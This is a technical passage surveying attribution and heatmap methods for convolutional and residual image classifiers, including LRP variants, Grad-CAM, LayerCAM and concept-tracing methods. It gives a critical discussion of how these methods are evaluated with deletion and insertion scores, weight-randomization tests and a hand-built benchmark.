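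Methods that use the z⁺ rule include deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one common version of LRP. Allowing some negative relevance doesn't necessarily prevent convergence, since the most common version of LRP that allows it also converges. PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal in the data, also converges in practice, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Guided Backpropagation and two related methods fail instead because they discard negative or small gradients during the backward pass.

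DeepLIFT was the only modified method that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight moves credit from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked these transfers, DeepLIFT converged too. The simplest version of LRP avoids convergence because it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM (which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer) also avoid it, as do methods that only alter the input and observe the output. Chen and colleagues point out that their rule should share DeepLIFT's advantage, since it handles neural networks in the same way.

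A common remedy uses the simplest version of LRP for the final dense layers and a converging version for the convolutions. On VGG-16, the output then affected the strength of whole regions of the heatmap, but not which details stood out within a region. The remedy did not solve the problem for ResNet-50. Its head averages over the 7×7 grid, so every position starts with the same list of relevances, and the grid is small enough for a few 3×3 convolutions to connect all its positions.

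Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went unnoticed because most test photographs show a single object, so nobody saw that the heatmap for another class looked the same. The failure can also be harmless, for example if local details in a brain scan are enough to diagnose a disease. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. But if a heatmap stays the same after someone randomizes the last layers, it can't explain why those layers chose one class over another.

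### Dividing relevance at a residual connection

An attribution method must divide the relevance that reaches the addition in a residual block between the skip (the route around the block) and the branch that computes the correction. Integrated gradients needs no separate rule for this, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. DeepLIFT treats the addition as a weighted sum and gives each part a multiplier of 1.

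Relevance propagation requires choosing how to divide relevance between the skip connection and the branch. Suppose the skip carries 3 and the branch adds a correction of −1, for an output of 2. Dividing in proportion gives the skip 3/2 of the relevance and the branch −1/2. If the correction is −2.9 instead, the shares are 30 and −29, so when the two values nearly cancel, small changes in the activations would produce large changes in the heatmap.

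Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared two rules that avoid this. Symmetric splitting gives half of the relevance to each route. Ratio-based splitting uses the absolute values hₛ and hₘ of the skip and the branch:

Rₛ = R · |hₛ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|) and Rₘ = R · |hₘ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|).

If the skip contributes 3 and the branch contributes −1, the skip gets 3/4 of the credit R and the branch gets 1/4. The shares always add up to R and can't explode, but the branch receives positive credit even though it lowered the activation. All other layers with weights use the z⁺ rule.

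Otsuki and colleagues tested the rules on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as the most relevant pixels are added one after another, minus the same area as those pixels are removed. They also tried sending all the relevance through the branch in the twelve of the sixteen blocks where the skip copies its input unchanged.

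| Splitting rule | Skips that copy their input get no relevance | All skips get relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Ratio-based | 0.510 | 0.545 |

The ratio-based rule with all skips also did better than other heatmap methods. Grad-CAM scored 0.371, its variant Score-CAM 0.355, conventional LRP 0.011 and integrated gradients −0.011. On a set of bird photographs, the new rule scored 0.582 and the best alternative, Score-CAM, scored 0.457.

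Much of this lead comes from rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels, a step unrelated to residual connections. Otsuki and colleagues added it because the relevance otherwise concentrates too heavily in irrelevant places. In their test, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. This gain of 0.134 was almost four times the largest difference between the splitting rules, and the unrounded heatmap was barely better than Grad-CAM. Otsuki and colleagues confirmed on 100 images that the relevance adds up to the predicted probability at three depths of the network, but rounding the heatmap generally changes that total.

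Both splitting rules keep every share non-negative, so the heatmap is again a product of non-negative matrices. The skips slow the convergence because they pass some relevance straight back. In the example with two neurons per layer, each layer shrinks the difference between the "cat" and "dog" explanations to 40% of its previous size, or to 70% if half of the relevance takes the skip. After sixteen blocks with skips, the difference would still fall to about 0.3% of its original size (0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.003), so the two heatmaps would be nearly the same. Otsuki and colleagues' main experiments don't compare heatmaps for different classes or randomize the later layers, so a high score doesn't rule out this failure.

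## Heatmaps for vision networks when each stage is explained

A rule for passing credit back through a chain produces a single heatmap over the input pixels. Researchers also draw heatmaps for individual stages to find out where in the network a decision forms. A stage's heatmap can show what the stage responds to in the image, what its output contributes to the final decision, or what a classifier attached to the stage would decide. These three kinds of heatmap can highlight different parts of the same image.

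Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a stork in a meadow, and stage 2 outputs two numbers, 5 for grass and 2 for a beak. The later stages compute the stork score as 0 × grass + 3 × beak. A classifier trained on the output of stage 2 might instead compute 1 × grass + 2 × beak, because storks often stand in grass.

| What the map shows | Grass | Beak |
|---|---|---|
| Response of stage 2 | 5 | 2 |
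| Contribution to the final score | 0 | 6 |
| Evidence used by the added classifier | 5 | 4 |

Only the second row describes the network's own decision.

### Grad-CAM explains the later part of the network

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, already cuts the network in two. It treats everything up to a chosen layer as a fixed feature extractor, g₁, and explains how the rest of the network, g₂, turns the features into a class score. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, write its formula as

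L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, Y is the class score, and Z is the number of grid positions. Each channel's weight αₖ is its average gradient. The map adds up the weighted channels at each position, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

Grad-CAM gives an almost exact attribution at the end of stage 4 of ResNet-50. The head averages each channel over 49 positions and multiplies the average by a weight wₖ, so the gradient is wₖ/49 at every position and averaging it loses no information. Before the ReLU, the map's values sum to the class score minus the head's bias, so the attribution is complete for a baseline where all activations are zero.

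With the ReLU, the map's values no longer add up to the class score. Suppose a grid has four positions and two channels, with weights 3 and −2. The first channel has an activation of 8 at one position, the second has an activation of 4 at another, and the rest are zero. The channel averages are 2 and 1, so the score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. Dividing the weighted activations by the four positions gives map values of 6 and −2, which also add up to 4. The ReLU removes the −2, which was the evidence against the class, and leaves a total of 6.

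The formula doesn't involve g₁. Grad-CAM gets from the 7×7 grid to the pixels by enlarging the map, so each of its 49 numbers covers about 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 image. This assumes that the activations at a position depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) lists the receptive fields of ResNet-50, the regions of pixels that can affect a single activation, as 43 pixels wide after stage 1, 99 after stage 2, 211 after stage 3 and 435 after stage 4. An activation in the middle of the last grid can therefore depend on every pixel in the image. The pixels beneath it may still matter most, but Grad-CAM doesn't check whether they do, and the smooth outlines of the enlarged map come from interpolation.

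*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) traces deep channels back to the pixels instead of enlarging them. The method starts with one channel's activations and multiplies them by the transposed derivatives of each frozen stage in turn. After each stage, it normalizes the signal and applies a scale and offset, which are trained to make the weighted sum of the channels' pictures reproduce the input image.

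In four networks, the picture from a single deep channel showed the whole scene. Shu also split the channels into those that raise the class score and those that lower it. The two groups had similar shares of their energy (squared pixel values) on the object, but the share was much higher in the sum of the two groups. So cancellation between channels can make a class heatmap focus on the object, even if no single channel does.

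Each picture starts from all positions of a channel, so the pictures don't show that a single cell of the 7×7 grid responds to the whole scene. On a scale where 100 means identical to the input, the corrections raised the reconstruction score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4.8 with raw gradients to 41.7. The corrections were trained to reproduce the scene, which may have made it more prominent in each channel's picture.

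### LayerCAM and earlier stages

Applying Grad-CAM at an earlier stage gives a finer grid, but the gradient there differs between positions, so averaging it can hide a channel's effect. For example, if a channel's activation is 1 at two positions with gradients of 2 and −2, the average gradient is 0 and the channel contributes nothing to the map.

LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives every position its own weight:

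L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)).

In the example, the map's value is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. After stage 1 of ResNet-50, the grid has 56×56 positions and each activation depends on a region only 43 pixels wide, so enlarging the map requires a much weaker assumption. LayerCAM still explains only the part of the network after the cut. Its values also don't add up to the change in the score, because it ignores negative gradients.

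### What hidden channels contribute in ResNet-50

The cancellation in this example seems to be common in early layers. Melander and Alaoui used integrated gradients, with ten steps at selected blocks, to measure how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the highest class score. They did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, summing contributions over the positions in each channel. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This relationship weakened with depth, so individual channels increasingly pushed the score in one direction.

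At every layer examined, contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth. Many of the channels active in a stage therefore have little effect on the decision.

Melander and Alaoui trained a sparse autoencoder to find channels that act together. This network reconstructs each image's list of contributions from a small number of patterns, which they call modes. The autoencoder received no class labels, but its modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes found from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

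They tested the modes by removing channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. Across the 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to reduce accuracy when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, close to the border between stages 2 and 3. Because these experiments intervene on the network, they are better evidence than a resemblance between a mode and a class.

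Melander and Alaoui also draw heatmaps for a chosen set of channels. Pixel i receives

Cᵢ = xᵢ · Σ_c Σ_p (∂Y/∂h_{c,p}) · (∂h_{c,p}/∂xᵢ),

where h_{c,p} is the activation of channel c at position p. The first derivative describes the network after the cut and the second describes the network before it, so the map needs no enlargement. For two modes related to "violin", the maps picked out shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. The values add up to the mode's contribution only approximately, because they use the slopes at a single image.

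These maps show what the activations at an interface contribute, which differs from what a stage contributes. A complete attribution has the same total at every interface, so the totals can't show which stage contributed most. To measure stage 2's contribution, an analyst has to compare the network with a version in which stage 2 does something else, for example with its corrections switched off. The result depends on which version the analyst chooses.

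### Tracing concepts from late layers to early ones

A heatmap shows where something is in an image but doesn't name it. Wang, Cui and Wang (2020), in *CHAIN*, describe the activations at each stage with named concepts and connect the concepts of neighbouring stages. They explain a ResNet-18 that recognizes 365 kinds of scene, using a dataset in which people have marked colours, materials, parts and objects pixel by pixel. Colours belong to stage 1, materials to stage 2, parts to stage 3, objects to stage 4 and scenes to the output. The method works backwards from the output:

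1. For each concept, fit a linear model that predicts from the activations at its layer whether the concept is present. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero.
2. For the image in question, switch off different sets of channels in the earlier layer and record how strongly the later concept responds. Fit a second linear model to these results, which gives each earlier channel a weight for the later concept.
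3. Find a few concepts of the earlier layer whose weights from step 1 combine to approximate the weights from step 2. The size of each concept in this combination is its contribution.

For one photograph of a pasture, CHAIN traced the prediction to a house, grass and a fence. It traced another object, a horse, to a torso, then to skin, and then to the colour orange. For photographs of houses with a hedge or a swimming pool, "house" contributed most to the prediction, followed by the hedge or pool.

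Step 2 goes further than a probe because it tests whether the later concept depends on the earlier channels. But CHAIN only looks for colours at stage 1 and objects at stage 4, so the sequence from scenes down to colours isn't a discovery about the network. The explanation would have the same form even if stage 4 relied directly on colour.

Kowal and colleagues derive concepts from the network's activations instead of fixing them in advance. They take 50 images of one class and use the last layer's activations to divide each image into regions. They then divide each region further using the activations of the layer before it, and so on. Each region goes through the network on its own, with the rest of the image set to zero. Regions with similar activations form a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt" in images of tow trucks.

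To connect an earlier concept to a later one, the method trains a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier concept's activations from those of random images, which gives a direction in the earlier layer. The strength of the connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step in this direction moves the later activations closer to the centre of that concept. If this happens for 45 out of 50 regions, the strength is 0.9. The strength measures how consistent the effect is, so even a tiny effect can have a strength of 1.

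Two checks support the method. Suppressing one of the discovered concepts at each of four layers reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. Concepts with stronger connections to the class also tended to produce higher class scores when the network received only the image regions that contain them. In three networks that Kowal and colleagues analysed at all layers, a class had about 20 concepts at 30–40% of the depth but only about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

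Kowal and colleagues also used the method to examine why ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but from stage 2 to stage 4 the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. They say only that this may have caused the error, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim because they only compared distances between activations. Editing the hood out of the photograph would test its effect directly.

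### Adding a head to each stage

Both of these methods leave the trained network unchanged. Sun and Liò (2025), in *Multi-Head Explainer*, instead add a module to the residual connections of a ResNet-18 and train the result. The module contains a gate that scales each channel of the activations x:

g = σ(W₁ · GAP(x + x_global)), and x becomes g ⊙ x.

GAP averages each channel over its grid, x_global is a feature map with information about the whole image, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. A channel with a gate value of 0.1 passes on a tenth of its activation.

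The module also has a head that predicts the class from W₂W₁ReLU(x + x_global) and has its own loss. No nonlinear step separates W₁ and W₂, so their product is a single matrix with one weight for each class-channel pair, which Sun and Liò call the equivalent matrix. Its weights turn the channels into a heatmap, much as Grad-CAM does at the last layer.

Before the map is drawn, one setting shrinks or removes negative weights, and another removes channels that support many classes. For example, a channel with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes has a share of 0.6 for the first class, and it counts for that class only if this share exceeds a threshold. The final heatmap is a weighted sum of the maps from all layers, Σ αₗCAMₗ, with αₗ typically set to 0.9. If αₗ is the same for all layers, it only rescales the total. A layer's influence then depends on how large the values in its map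 are, which may have little to do with the layer's importance for the decision.

| Dataset | With added modules | Published ResNet-18 result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.57% | 69.75% |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 95.18% | 90.90% |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT scans) | 97.66% | 95.10% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 96.66% | 96.30% |
| TissueMNIST (kidney tissue) | 66.81% | 68.10% |

Accuracy improved on four datasets and fell on TissueMNIST. Adding the modules to BERT, a language model, also lowered its accuracy at classifying news articles, from 94.56% to 93.63%. The ResNet comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the modules, because the baselines come from other people's training runs. For 1,000 classes, the modules add about 2.6 million parameters to a network that has about 11.7 million.

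These changes affect the explanation as well as accuracy. Engineers can remove the heads after training, but the gates and retrained weights remain, so the heatmaps describe a different network from the original ResNet-18. The heads at the early layers don't contribute to the new network's final prediction. Their maps show what those heads would use, like the last row of the stork table. A class may look easy to recognize at an early layer because training with a head at that layer made it so.

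Sun and Liò advise placing the modules on the connections that reduce resolution, where they found better explanations and higher accuracy, particularly in early layers. This fits the evidence from residual networks that new features arise at these points.

### Reserving channels for classes

Farvardin and Chapman designed a network, FA-CNN, whose channels keep the same role from layer to layer. Each layer L computes

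X_L = ReLU((1 − β)X_{L−1} + β tanh(F(X_{L−1}))), with β = 1/L.

The tanh function keeps each correction between −1 and 1. Multiplying both sides by L shows what the formula does:

L·X_L = ReLU((L − 1)·X_{L−1} + tanh(F(X_{L−1}))).

The quantity L·X_L is a running total that each layer can change by at most 1. In a network with 24 layers, dividing this total by 24 gives scaled activations that change by at most 1/24 per layer. Where the resolution drops, the limit applies after the earlier maps are shrunk to match the smaller size.

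The head has no trained weights. With 600 channels and 100 classes, the first six channels belong to the first class, the next six to the second, and so on. The network computes each class score by averaging the class's six channels over all positions, then divides it by the sum of all class scores. Before this division, the gradient of a class score is the same for all activations in the class's own channels and zero for the others. The average of the six channels at each position therefore equals the Grad-CAM map up to a constant factor, and a single run of the network produces the maps for all 100 classes.

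In a photograph of a stork, the early layers' maps for "stork" highlighted the grass in the background. This highlighting faded after layer 9, and from layer 12 on the maps agreed well with Grad-CAM. Farvardin and Chapman interpret this change as showing how many layers the network needed to tell the stork from its background.

That interpretation is reliable only at the last layer, where the map shows contributions to the score. The scaled activations can change by half of their full range between layers 12 and 24, so the limit on each step doesn't determine what an early map means. The corrections also mix channels, so early responses in the channels reserved for the stork aren't necessarily evidence for a stork. Activity on grass in one of those channels might help a later layer recognize another class.

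The design loses little accuracy on small problems. FA-CNN reached 77.03% on CIFAR-100 and 81.78% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 78.10% and 83.44% for the best ResNets with a standard training procedure. At six channels per class, a version for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 6,000 channels in every layer. FA-CNN also can't show evidence against a class, because its activations are never negative.

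### Deletion and insertion scores

Otsuki and colleagues scored heatmaps for ResNet-50 by subtracting a deletion score from an insertion score. Other researchers report the two separately. A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the class probability falls quickly as the pixels it ranks highest are removed, and a high insertion score, because the probability rises quickly as those pixels are added to a blank image.

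Both scores depend on the output of the whole network, so they can only evaluate claims about contributions to that output. A map of what stage 1 responds to could be accurate and still get a poor score. When Farvardin and Chapman removed pixels according to maps from layers 18 and 24, the maps from layer 24 scored better for both FA-CNN and Grad-CAM. The maps from layer 18 could still represent that layer accurately.

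The ranking of methods can also depend on how much of the image their maps cover. On PathMNIST, when Sun and Liò masked the highlighted regions, the network's confidence fell by an average of 43% for Multi-Head Explainer and 15% for Grad-CAM. They then weighted each drop by the map's area, favouring maps that cover about a quarter of the image, and the scores became almost equal, at 0.071 for Multi-Head Explainer and 0.065 for Grad-CAM. On BloodMNIST, Grad-CAM led by 78% to 72% before the weighting, but Multi-Head Explainer led by 0.189 to 0.111 after it.

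Removing pixels also produces images unlike the training images, so the probability may fall because the image is unusual. Retraining the network on the altered images avoids this problem, but the test then evaluates a different network.

### Randomizing the weights of chosen layers

Another test replaces the trained weights of some layers with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produce heatmaps that depend on neither the trained model nor its training data, as Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) note in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. This can happen when a credit rule loses information from the later layers, as some have been proven to do.

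For stage maps, the result we should expect depends on what the map shows. Consider three maps drawn at the end of stage 2, with an added head that reads only the output of that stage:

| Weights randomized | Map of responses | Map of contributions | Map from the added head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Stages 3 and 4 | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
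| Added head | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

### A chain with a known answer

To compare heatmaps with a known answer, Brandt and colleagues built a network by hand as a chain of two sub-models. The first has four convolutional layers and detects five small patterns, which they call concepts. The second has three dense layers and chooses a class based on where the concepts appear in a 3×3 grid. For example, one class requires a concept at exactly one of two positions, and another requires a concept to be absent from four positions. The network computes "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), as in the worked example on passing credit. Because they chose every weight, they could trace the influence of each pixel from the last layer to the first.

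Grad-CAM failed at the interface between the two sub-models. Suppose a channel has nine positions and a concept appears at positions 1 and 5, but only position 1 matters for the class. The gradient is then 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this to 1/9 for the whole channel, so it highlights both appearances equally. By its formula, LayerCAM would highlight only the one at position 1, although Brandt and colleagues didn't test it.

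None of the 14 methods tested fully explained a decision based on the absence of a concept. Many methods don't pass credit back through an inactive ReLU, so the positions where the concept is missing receive no credit.

Brandt and colleagues also compared deletion and insertion scores with a measure of correctness. This measure combines how closely the heatmap matches the true values at the relevant pixels with how much of its credit falls on those pixels. A perfect heatmap scores 1. RISE, one of the methods below, hides random parts of the image and records the output.

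| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correctness, including sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

RISE has better deletion and insertion scores than gradient × input, but less than half its correctness. Brandt and colleagues caution that the RISE heatmaps seemed shifted for a reason they couldn't identify. Guided Backpropagation has the best insertion score of all the methods but only moderate correctness. A good deletion or insertion score is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap assigns the right credit to each pixel.

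The known answer depends on a convention. For "a and b", Brandt and colleagues give both inputs full credit, whereas Shapley values would give each half. For "a or b", they divide the credit among the active inputs. They acknowledge that integrated gradients also has an advantage in this test. It compares the image with a darker one, and darkening a pixel removes the patterns that most classes require. A photograph has no colour that reliably indicates that nothing is there, so the method's high score may not carry over to trained networks.
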